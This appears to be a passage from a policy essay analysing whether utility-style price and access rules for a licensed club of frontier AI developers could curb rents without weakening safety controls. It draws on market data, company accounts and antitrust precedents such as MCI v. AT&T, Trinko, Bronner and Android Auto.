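# Utility-style price and access rules for a closed club of licensed frontier AI developers

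## The proposal and the bargain behind it

Utility-style regulation of frontier AI is a proposal to govern the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, much as governments have governed railways and electricity suppliers. The law shields a few firms from new rivals, and in return those firms must serve customers fairly, at prices that a public authority controls. In one version, several governments agree for safety reasons that only a handful of developers, working under common rules, may build frontier models. These developers, called licensees, form the club. Their customers include downstream firms, which build products on a licensee's model and may compete with the licensee's own products. The central question is whether price and access rules can hold down the club's profits without weakening the safety controls that justified closing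 it.

No multilateral club of this kind exists. Evidence about how one would behave has to come from the current AI market, proposals that no legislature has enacted, and older regulated industries, none of which is a close match.

### How a safety licence shelters incumbents

Limiting entry is meant to improve safety. Inspectors can follow every large training run at five companies far more easily than at fifty, and each extra developer is one more place from which a dangerous model might escape. Competition may also add to the danger. Vipra and Korinek (2023) observed in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that competitive pressure might push producers to deploy sooner and spend less on safety research, while a concentrated industry might take fuller account of accidents and misuse.

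The same limit also affects prices. In an open market, a developer that charges far above its costs invites a newcomer to undercut it. If the licensing authority admits no newcomers, that threat disappears, and licensees can keep the difference as rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep capital and effort in the business after fixed costs and risk. They can do this without conspiring, though they may also keep competing hard with one another, in which case the rent will be small. But a few sellers who know that nobody else can join will find it easier to match each other's prices than a large, changing group would. Every licensee also gains from arguing that the next applicant is unsafe, and outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a licensee who argues this is being honest.

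Competition from weaker models still puts some limit on what licensees can charge. Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition among models behind the frontier, many of them open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A licensee therefore has pricing power only over tasks for which a second-best model is not good enough. How much power that gives licensees today has to be judged from market shares and company accounts.

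The worry is partly about overcharging and partly about the structure of the industry, which has four layers. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell processors; cloud companies put the processors in data centres and rent out computing time; model developers use that time to train and run models; and application firms use the models in products, such as a tool that reviews contracts. An application firm seldom holds a copy of the model it depends on. Its software sends each request through an API (application programming interface) to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The servers return the answer, and the seller bills by the token, a small unit of text.

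This arrangement gives the developer a good deal of power over its customers. The developer can raise the price, slow the service, hold back its newest model or cut a customer off. The arrangement also makes many safety controls possible, since the developer can monitor and refuse requests that pass through its own servers. Any rule that limits the developer's power over customers has to leave room for those controls. The commercial temptation to use that power is strongest where the developer also sells applications. Vipra and Korinek warned in particular that producers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) could carry their market power into downstream markets where competition would otherwise have kept prices low.

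### The public-utility bargain

A public utility is protected from new competitors and in return must serve the public at regulated prices. Companies have sometimes wanted this deal. Samuel Insull, the American electricity magnate, argued in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted". Phenomenal World (2026) recounts that he did so to head off municipalization, the takeover of private power companies by cities. Companies also found the deal easy to escape. Utility holding companies built pyramids of subsidiaries that state regulators could not reach and shifted risk onto small investors. The largest collapsed in the Depression, before federal regulation arrived. A club of AI developers spread over several countries would have similar regulatory gaps.

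American law has applied these principles to many businesses besides electricity and water. In October 2026 the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, in *AI as a Public Utility*, listed railways, shipping, trucking and airlines; power and pipelines; the post, telegraph, telephone and broadcasting; banking; and, at one time or another, wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses, insurers and blacksmiths who shod horses. Sitaraman describes a family resemblance among them, though no mechanical test picked them out. They tend to supply an input that many other activities need, and to sell a service, which buyers cannot trade among themselves as they could a good. Competition among them also tends to work badly, for one of several reasons. One or a few firms may be able to meet all demand most cheaply (natural monopoly or oligopoly), the service may gain value as more people use it, customers may find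 switching too costly, or neighbouring firms may have to connect with each other, as postal services do.

Lawmakers regulated them to prevent high prices, poor service and favouritism between similar customers, but also to get networks built at scale, continuous service and universal access. Many of the protections were for business customers. A farmer or manufacturer could invest with more confidence if the railway had to carry the goods at a fair rate. Sitaraman notes that this mixture of aims leads some people to call the field antimonopoly law and others to call it regulatory capture, because regulated businesses can benefit too. Either description could fit a licensed AI club, depending on how well its rules worked.

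Frontier models fit parts of the pattern because they are inputs to other businesses and developers sell them as a service. Whether they are natural monopolies is disputed. Vipra and Korinek thought the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, because training is expensive and each further use costs little, so average cost falls as use grows. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects that conclusion and disputes three arguments for it: high fixed and low marginal costs, the claim that more users bring more training data and so better models, and the market's present concentration.

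This dispute matters less for a closed club, because the licence limits entry whether or not the technology would, but it matters a good deal for the choice of remedy. If frontier AI is a natural monopoly, extra licences would duplicate huge costs and regulators would have to control prices anyway. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the least burdensome way to lower high prices may be to issue a few more licences, and utility rules are worthwhile only where safety prevents that.

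The analogy with power companies is also weak on the duty to serve, which cannot simply be copied from electricity law into AI law. A power company has little reason to ask what customers do with its electricity, but a licensed AI developer must ask how customers will use its models and sometimes refuse service, because doing otherwise would defeat the purpose of the licence.

### Four tools for four harms

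Discussions of "utility regulation" often conflate four tools that address different problems. A non-discrimination duty addresses favouritism by requiring the licensee to treat similar customers, and its own products, alike in price, speed, quality and access. Mandated wholesale access addresses refusal to deal by requiring the licensee to sell model use to firms that will build on it or resell it. FRAND terms (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) address nominal offers with conditions no sensible rival would accept, such as handing over customer lists, but do not themselves fix a price. Rate regulation addresses overcharging by having a public authority set or cap the price.

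A non-discrimination rule and a price cap are each inadequate alone, as an invented example shows. A downstream firm and a licensee both review contracts for law firms at $10 each. Running the model costs the licensee $3 a contract, but it charges every buyer $9, including its own contract-review team, so it does not discriminate. With $2 of other costs, the downstream firm loses $1 on each contract. The licensee's team records the same loss, but its $9 stays within the company, which as a whole spends $5 and takes in $10. Equal treatment therefore excludes the rival as effectively as favouritism would. A price cap alone fails because a licensee that can choose its customers can comply with a $4 cap by declining to sell to the rival.

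### How the idea developed

The case for treating AI developers as utilities goes back at least to September 2023, when Vipra and Korinek wrote about a market that OpenAI clearly led. Their first recommendation was to keep that market open to challengers. Their second was that producers of the most advanced models "may need to be regulated akin to public utilities", with reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access rights. They also warned that concentration could contribute to regulatory capture.

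Tejas Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), moved the argument from economics to law. They looked at the whole supply chain and drew on older legal tools: structural separation (which bars a firm from owning businesses in neighbouring layers), non-discrimination requirements and interoperability requirements. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) then brought the idea to a wider public. It compared foundation models to electric infrastructure and cited the developers' own reports that their models were close to helping novices make biological weapons.

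In 2026 the proposals became more specific. A January paper on "AI neutrality", listed in Vanderbilt University's *governing artificial intelligence*, starts from startups' dependence on foundation models, and a draft neutrality law now exists. A March paper from the same programme, "After the AI Crash", includes utility-style regulation among the reforms that Congress might take up after a financial collapse of the industry. By October Sitaraman had cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as foreseeing intelligence sold as "a utility like electricity or water", although that comparison does not commit anyone to regulated prices. All of this work addresses concentration that arose in the market, rather than a club that governments closed on purpose. The case for duties is arguably stronger for such a club, because the public itself would be granting the protection.

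### The requests of autumn 2026

The closest current development is a series of requests from the leading laboratories, mainly to the United States government. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for mandatory testing with a power to block releases. Anthropic had also raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in development, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) pointed out that antitrust law might forbid one. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules that would include independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

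Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, sets out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of the second "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reasonably answers the fear of falling behind a rival, but it would also draw a competition lawyer's attention. The other large laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

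Accounts differ on how broad the requested antitrust exemption was. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and that Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for any exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had meanwhile tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill.

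Critics on the right and the left called this a cartel in the making. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) was the bluntest, accusing the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accuses the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against agreements that restrain trade. Stan notes that the complaint rests almost wholly on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It cites the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies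 knew the legal risk. The complaint does not allege price fixing, but a subscriber who pays the same fee for a model that improves more slowly suffers a comparable loss. These allegations are not evidence that the companies earn rents.

Lawyers disagree about whether safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about this in November. One position it offered them was that existing principles are already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from other cooperation.

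On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation at the White House. On 30 November they again asked for measures beyond it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises Amodei's second essay as seeking mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next, and government authority to block training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. As of 2 December Congress had passed none of these measures, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

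Every measure on that list concerns safety or pace, and none imposes a duty to serve customers or limits prices, so the proposal does not yet include the bargain that Insull accepted in 1910. The measures, as VandeHei and Allen report them, also do not close the list of developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, nevertheless called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but small developers cannot. One reply is to apply the rules only above a threshold of size or capability, so that they slow the leaders and let others catch up. This partly answers Sacks while the frontier stays open, but it would not help a company that caught up with the licensees after the club had stopped admitting members.

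## Finding out whether the licensees earn rents

A regulator that suspects a closed club of overcharging needs more evidence than high prices, because those prices may only recover the cost of development. The inquiry therefore has four steps: decide which products compete with the licensees' models, measure how concentrated sales are, compare prices with full costs, and test whether customers can switch suppliers. Comparing prices with costs is the step most likely to go wrong, as a hypothetical market shows.

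### A price above marginal cost is not yet a rent

Suppose three licensees sell identical model use. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the total quantity sold, and each extra unit costs 20 to supply (the marginal cost). Each licensee chooses its output taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition.

A licensee that sells q units earns (80 − Q) × q. Selling one more unit brings in the margin of 80 − Q but also lowers the price by 1 on the q units it already sells, so it stops expanding when 80 − Q = q. With three identical firms, Q = 3q, so q = 20, Q = 60 and the price is 40. Each firm earns 20 per unit on 20 units, or 400, and together they earn 1,200.

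If the three collude, they choose the total output Q that maximizes (80 − Q) × Q. That output is 40, which raises the price to 60 and joint profit to 1,600. If each firm also has a fixed cost of 300 for training its model, fixed costs total 900.

| | Price | Quantity | Profit before fixed costs | Rent after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equals marginal cost | 20 | 80 | 0 | −900 |
| Price just covers all costs | 33.5 | 66.5 | 900 | 0 |
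| Three independent firms | 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Three colluding firms | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 700 |

At a price of 40, the firms charge twice their marginal cost, but they spend three quarters of the resulting profit on training. If training cost each firm 400, the rent would be zero at the same price and mark-up. If it cost each firm 550, even the cartel would lose money. A regulator who forced the price down to the marginal cost of 20 would bankrupt all three firms. So neither a high mark-up nor a loss is enough to show whether the firms are colluding.

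Rent also understates the harm. Collusion raises the firms' profit by 400 but leaves buyers 1,000 worse off, because they pay more for what they still buy and go without 20 units they valued above the cost of making them.

### Which products compete

Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether a hypothetical sole seller of a group of products would profit from raising their price by 5 or 10 per cent. If too many customers would leave, the authority adds the product they would switch to and repeats the test. For AI, a regulator might start with the licensed models that downstream firms use for programming through an API, then add open-weight models, then older licensed ones. The answer will differ by task, because there are many substitutes for a model that drafts routine emails but few for one that can run a week-long software project.

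This test misleads when the price is already too high. In the example, colluding firms that raised their price from 60 to 66 would see joint profit fall from 1,600 to 1,564, because buyers would cut back. A regulator might conclude that the firms face plenty of outside competition, when in fact they are already charging the price that maximizes their joint profit. The same 10 per cent increase from 40 would raise joint profit from 1,200 to 1,344. Antitrust lawyers call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 American case about DuPont's wrapping film. To avoid it, the regulator should start from prices recorded before the club closed. Even then, finding that licensees have pricing power does not settle whether their models are legally indispensable to rivals, which is a stricter test.

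### Who holds the market

The most-cited market shares come from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a December 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. It put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 per cent and Google's at 21 per cent. The usual measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. These three companies alone bring the index to 2,770, and American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

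Menlo invests in Anthropic, the company it ranked first. Its figures may still be right, but a regulator should not base a case on them. People often quote the shares beside Menlo's total of $37 billion, but they are not shares of that total, which covers all business spending on generative AI, including applications and infrastructure. If Anthropic had 40 per cent of the $37 billion, that would be $14.8 billion, more than three times its entire 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion.

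OpenAI ranks first by total revenue. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. That is almost three times Anthropic's revenue, and it includes ChatGPT's large consumer business, which Menlo's business-only shares leave out. All the 2025 figures are badly out of date, since Anthropic took in more than three times its 2025 revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

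Better market-share data would still not show whether the licensees earn rents. Three equal firms score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index whether they compete at a price of 40 or collude at 60. Once licensing has fixed the number of sellers, the regulator learns more from prices and costs than from concentration.

### Prices, costs and margins

The price of any fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates of a tenfold fall each year, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a thirteenfold fall, by the research group Epoch AI. On the first estimate, a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $60 in 2021 and six cents in 2024.

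This trend is good for buyers but is weak evidence about rent. If the cost of running such a model fell even faster than its price, the seller's margin grew. The trend also tracks the price of abilities that older models already had, while a licensee's pricing power lies in its newest model. Price per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens and finishes a job in 200,000, while another charges $5 and needs 600,000. The job costs $2 on the first model and $3 on the second, even though the second charges half as much per token. A regulator should therefore track the price of completed tasks.

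The best evidence on costs is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.28 billion and a "cost of revenue" (the cost of serving customers) of $2.4 billion, which gives a gross margin of about 85 per cent. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had used data on computing costs to estimate a margin of about 44 per cent for the second quarter. Much of the gap probably comes from different accounting for the computing power Anthropic uses to develop new models.

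An 85 per cent gross margin corresponds to the example's profit before fixed costs, and we can infer just as little about rent from it. Counting all computing and other operating costs changes the result. In the table below, first-quarter revenue comes from the data company Sacra, and revenue for the other two quarters comes from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the second-quarter compute cost. The other two compute costs follow from growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, took from the filing.

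| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | about $3.4bn | $1.40 | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | about $9.8bn | $1.72 | −$0.6bn |

(The company's headline net loss for the nine months, $104.0 billion, is mostly an accounting effect of its own rising valuation and has no bearing on rent.)

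Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The donation charge is not a cost of supplying AI, and without it the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's own adjusted margin as 15 per cent, but that figure also excludes pay in shares, which is a cost of supplying AI.

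Whether the 8 per cent includes any rent depends on how much capital was used to earn it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and the amount it still holds at $131 billion, so the business has used up only about $10 billion. A 10 per cent return on that would be $1 billion a year, while four quarters like the adjusted third quarter would produce nearly $6 billion in profit. On these figures, Anthropic may already be earning some rent.

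The arithmetic leaves out risk, however. If investors back four developers with $10 billion each and three fail, the survivor must earn a return on $40 billion for the investors to break even, and anyone who studies only the survivor will mistake the return on the other $30 billion for rent. Much of Anthropic's risk is also still to come. It has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure, and Tully found that 70 per cent by value of the main contracts in the original filing were non-cancellable. A closed club would remove part of the risk by keeping out rivals, so investors should need a smaller return on money they put in after the club closes than on money they put in before.

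OpenAI's accounts show no sign of rent in 2025, when it made an operating loss of $20.92 billion on costs of $34 billion. But close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder. A developer that pays an investor a generous price for computing power can report a loss while the investor collects the rent. A regulator therefore has to look at the terms of such supply contracts as well as the licensee's profit. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic has not disclosed what it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or what it earns through each of them.

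They also point out that the filing omits the number of tokens Anthropic processed and its revenue and cost per token, although American rules require oil companies to report output, average price and average production cost using common definitions. Outsiders therefore cannot compare price with cost for any particular model. A licensing authority could require the data as a condition of the licence.

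A regulator would still have to decide whether to use average or marginal cost. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has leased its aircraft in advance. Another passenger costs almost nothing until the planes are full, when the airline must charter another plane at a high price. Anthropic's average cost of serving customers was about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. During a shortage, the marginal cost could be far higher, so a high price might only reflect scarce chips.

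### Whether customers can leave

Customers limit what a seller can charge when they can easily leave. At a price of 100 and an 85 per cent margin, a 5 per cent price increase stops being profitable once it drives away about 5.6 per cent of sales, because the seller loses 85 on each lost sale and gains 5 on each remaining one.

Most of Anthropic's customers are formally free to leave. Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO* that nearly half of revenue in that period came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can try a rival model more easily if the same marketplace sells it.

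Some customers seem to be leaving Anthropic, or at least putting new spending elsewhere. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. In the same quarter, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth, which Nolan reads as a possible sign of price competition. This evidence isn't proof, since a company growing this fast may also slow for lack of computing power, but it suggests more competition than one would expect from a cartel.

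Lorica notes that models released within the previous six months earned more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This shows that customers abandon old models quickly, but many of them moved to a newer model from the same company. A regulator would learn more from the share of a customer's work that moves to another developer after a price rise, which it could collect from the marketplaces. It should also watch contract terms. Anthropic has been steering business customers towards multi-year deals with fixed minimum spending in return for cheaper tokens. Such a deal is an ordinary volume discount in an open market, but in a club of three or four it could lock in the customers whom another licensee would need to win.

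### Natural monopoly or a race that restarts

The rent a closed club would add depends partly on how many developers an open market could support. In the example, a single developer serving the whole market would save 600 in duplicated training. If it charged the monopoly price of 60, buyers and sellers together would gain 2,100 compared with having no market, the same as with three independent firms. If a regulator limited the price to about 24, just enough to cover the firm's costs, they would gain nearly 2,900. This larger gain is the economic case for utility regulation, but it assumes that the regulator knows the costs and that a single developer would improve its models as fast as three rivals would.

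Vipra and Korinek argued that frontier AI tends toward natural monopoly because training is costly, one developer can produce several models more cheaply than separate firms could, early leaders have an advantage, and data, computing power and skilled staff are scarce. They also rejected a leaked Google memo's argument that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from rivals. Anthropic's accounts support them on one point, since serving customers costs the company little relative to what they pay.

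The same accounts raise a difficulty for the theory. A power company builds a grid once and uses it for decades, whereas Anthropic must replace its main product about twice a year. A leader that has to win its customers again with every model is in a weaker position than a natural monopolist usually is. OpenAI's clear lead in 2023 did not stop Anthropic from reaching $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter three years later.

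Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI at this stage. Barnett argues that digital markets look entrenched until a newcomer overturns them, as happened when the iPhone and Android phones displaced Nokia and BlackBerry. Barnett also finds that AI developers usually work with several large technology platforms rather than tying themselves to one.

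The sceptics, including Goldstein and Salib, have the stronger argument about today's market, where several developers are spending enormous sums and still overtaking one another. But it does not apply to a closed club. Apple was new to phones when it displaced Nokia, and a licensing authority that had closed the phone market in 2006 would have kept Apple out. If Barnett is right, newcomers keep digital markets competitive, and licensing would exclude them. Licensees could still overtake one another, so some competitive pressure would remain.

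In the example, a fourth independent firm would push the price down to 36 and earn 256, less than its fixed cost of 300, so it would stay out even without a licensing rule. A cartel charging 60 would attract it, because if the cartel held its output steady, the newcomer could sell 20 units at a price of 40 and earn 400, more than its fixed cost. With these numbers, closing the market protects the licensees' profits only if they collude.

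That result depends on the size of the market. If buyers wanted twice as much at every price, four independent firms would earn 512 each, and limiting licences to three would protect even honest competitors from new entrants. Demand for AI is growing much faster than that, but so is spending on training. If both grow at the same rate, the number of developers the market can support may hardly change.

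### Open-weight models as a ceiling on prices

Licensees also face competition from open-weight models. Several hosts can sell access to the same model, which keeps its price close to the cost of running it. A licensee can charge at most that price plus whatever extra a customer would pay for the licensee's better quality.

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and trail the frontier by some months. One of these companies, DeepSeek, showed how suddenly a cheap rival can appear when it released R1 in January 2025. Nicolas recounts that R1 ranked second among the 105 models Epoch AI tracked, at a fraction of its rivals' price, and that a week after its release the chip designer Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day. That loss reflects investors' alarm rather than any change in what customers paid. But Lorica, writing in October 2026, sees open-weight models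 pulling prices down and expects more companies to have credible alternatives for at least some of their work.

Open-weight models have not stopped customers from paying for the best models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026 while these alternatives were available. If most of that revenue comes from models less than six months old, much of it probably comes from models that had no open-weight equal at the time. Open-weight competition seems to hold down prices for routine work and limit how long a licensee can charge a premium for anything else. It probably has much less effect on the price of the newest model in its first months.

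A licensing regime might ban these substitutes for the serious reason that nobody can withdraw published weights or monitor what people do with them. How much a ban costs buyers depends on whether the licensees collude. Suppose that in the example an open-weight model stops anyone charging more than 45. Independent licensees charge 40, so a ban would not change their price. Colluding licensees could charge at most 45, for a rent of 475, but a ban would let them charge 60, for a rent of 700.

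The form of the restriction matters as well:

- A ban on publishing new weights leaves the old ones in circulation, so the price ceiling weakens gradually as the licensed models improve.
- A ban on using or hosting foreign open-weight models takes effect at once, but mainly on law-abiding firms, since a criminal can keep a copy.
- A capability threshold, below which anyone may publish, preserves competition for ordinary work. If the threshold stays fixed while the frontier advances, the range of tasks that only licensees can do grows every year.
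- A ban on distillation, which means training a new model on another's outputs, may slow the substitutes without mentioning them. Vipra and Korinek noted that some early open models had learned in this way from closed ones.

If the club did not include China, Chinese open-weight models would remain on sale in some countries and be banned in others. The regulator could then compare the licensees' prices for the same service in the two groups of countries, after allowing for taxes and local costs. Persistently higher prices where the models were banned would suggest that the ban was giving the licensees rents. The comparison fails if the licensees charge one worldwide price. Governments should therefore also record prices and costs per task for a year or so before any ban begins, because there may be no competitive price to compare with afterwards.

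## Choosing the legal basis: competition law, statute or licence condition

A regulator that finds licensees earning rents, or shutting out downstream firms, needs legal power to make them supply. That power could come from existing competition law, a new statute aimed at a class of companies, or a condition in the licence. Nobody has yet issued a frontier licence, so this section compares the three by applying existing law to a hypothetical club and drawing on precedents from older industries.

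| | What someone must prove | Time needed | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Market dominance and an unlawful refusal | Months for a temporary order, years for a final one | Supply to rivals, fines or damages |
| Statute | That the company fits the statute's definition | Years to pass, then months to apply | The duties the legislature wrote |
| Licence condition | That the licensee broke the condition | None after the licence begins, but a law must first authorise it | Supply, prices and reporting |

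### The American test and its narrowing

American law usually lets a company choose its customers, even if it is a monopolist. The essential facilities doctrine is an exception for an input that rivals need, cannot reasonably duplicate, and that its owner could share. Its standard form comes from *MCI v. AT&T*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1983. MCI sold long-distance calls but could reach most customers only through AT&T's local networks, and AT&T refused to connect it. The court required four elements:

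1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Monopoly control would be the hardest element to prove for a frontier model. American courts rarely find a monopoly where a company has less than half the market, and the largest model developer has 40 per cent, according to Menlo's figures. In a club of three equal licensees, none would be a monopolist, even if all three charged monopoly prices. A claimant could propose a narrower market, such as models able to run a week-long software project, but one licensee's lead in that market might last only until the next release.

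The other elements look easier to prove. The licensing rule would stop the claimant from duplicating the model. Denial is clear when a licensee closes an account, but less so when it quotes an unworkable price or holds back its newest model. Supply is feasible in principle because the licensee already serves many customers through its API. But the licensee could say that it has no spare computing power or that the customer is dangerous, and a judge would struggle to check either claim.

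The Supreme Court has since made such cases much harder to win. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that ended a joint lift pass with a smaller rival and then refused to sell the rival lift tickets even at full retail price. In *Trinko* (2004), a federal statute already required Verizon to share its local telephone network, and a customer of a rival company complained that Verizon was filling rivals' orders badly. The Court rejected the antitrust claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability. It added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, and that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel access.

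According to *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022), most federal appeals courts now demand proof that makes it nearly impossible to win a case over a refusal to deal with rivals. Hovenkamp argues that the courts have confused two kinds of refusal. Suppose a company owns the only satellites that can deliver fast internet to rural homes. Making it let rivals sell satellite internet over them would take away much of its reward for building them. Making it carry rival internet-telephone services would leave it with its satellite monopoly and only stop it from extending that monopoly to telephony. Hovenkamp would let courts treat a refusal to carry those telephone services like tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

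On this view, a contract-review firm that a licensee cuts off would have a fairly good claim, while a firm that wants to resell raw model access in competition with the licensee's own API would have a weak one. Hovenkamp would reject the reseller's claim unless another body of law, such as regulation, removed the owner's right to exclude rivals. A licence could remove that right. No American court has adopted Hovenkamp's scheme.

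### From Bronner to Android Auto

European competition law also began with a strict test. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a dominant rival's nationwide home-delivery network. The Court of Justice of the European Union required that access be indispensable, with "no actual or potential substitute in existence" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2025). The refusal also had to be likely to eliminate competition and to lack an objective justification. To prove indispensability, the publisher had to show that even a paper with a circulation like its rival's could not support a second network, not just that its own paper was too small to do so.

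The court relaxed this test for platforms in February 2025. Google had refused to make Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's dashboard, work with JuicePass, an electric-car charging app from the Italian energy company Enel. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) points out that JuicePass was succeeding without access, so access was hardly indispensable. The CJEU (2025) nevertheless found that a refusal can be abusive if the dominant company built the platform partly for outsiders to use. Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) explains that an authority may require the owner to develop a missing connection, in return for appropriate payment, unless security or technical reasons justify the refusal.

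A frontier model sold through an API fits this ruling well, because the developer built the API for other firms. A model that the developer uses only for its own research looks more like Bronner's delivery network, so the strict test would probably still apply. A licensee therefore has some reason to keep its best model away from outside customers from the start. Under the security defence, a licensee could refuse a dangerous customer but would have to justify the refusal.

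Some lawyers want to keep the test strict. Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, published six months before the ruling, accepts that the most capable general-purpose models could become essential inputs if the market settles on one proprietary model. But it argues that developers will invest less if they expect to have to share the results, and that regulators should count failures such as Windows Phone as well as successes when they judge whether a large technology company has earned enough. Zapata Sevilla would relax the requirement of indispensability but condemn a refusal only when its sole plausible purpose is to exclude competitors. One objective sign of that purpose would be that the company gave up short-term profit to harm a rival, as in *Aspen Skiing*.

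That argument is reasonable for an open market but weaker for a closed club. A licensee that no newcomer can challenge faces less risk on new investment and needs less protection from having to share. The sole-purpose test would also be easy to evade, because a licensee could nearly always cite safety as a second purpose.

European law still requires dominance, which courts presume at a market share of 50 per cent, but several companies can be dominant together. In the *Flat Glass* case of 1992, a European court said this could happen when companies share a technological lead through agreements or licences. A frontier club resembles that example, but a claimant would have to show that the licensees act as one in the market.

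Competition cases are slow in both jurisdictions. MCI sued in 1974, nine years before the appeal decision. In *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, Italy's competition authority ruled against Google on 27 April 2021 (Castillo de la Torre, 2025). The European court answered the Italian judges' questions almost four years later, and the case then had to go back to Italy.

### A facility that nobody else may build

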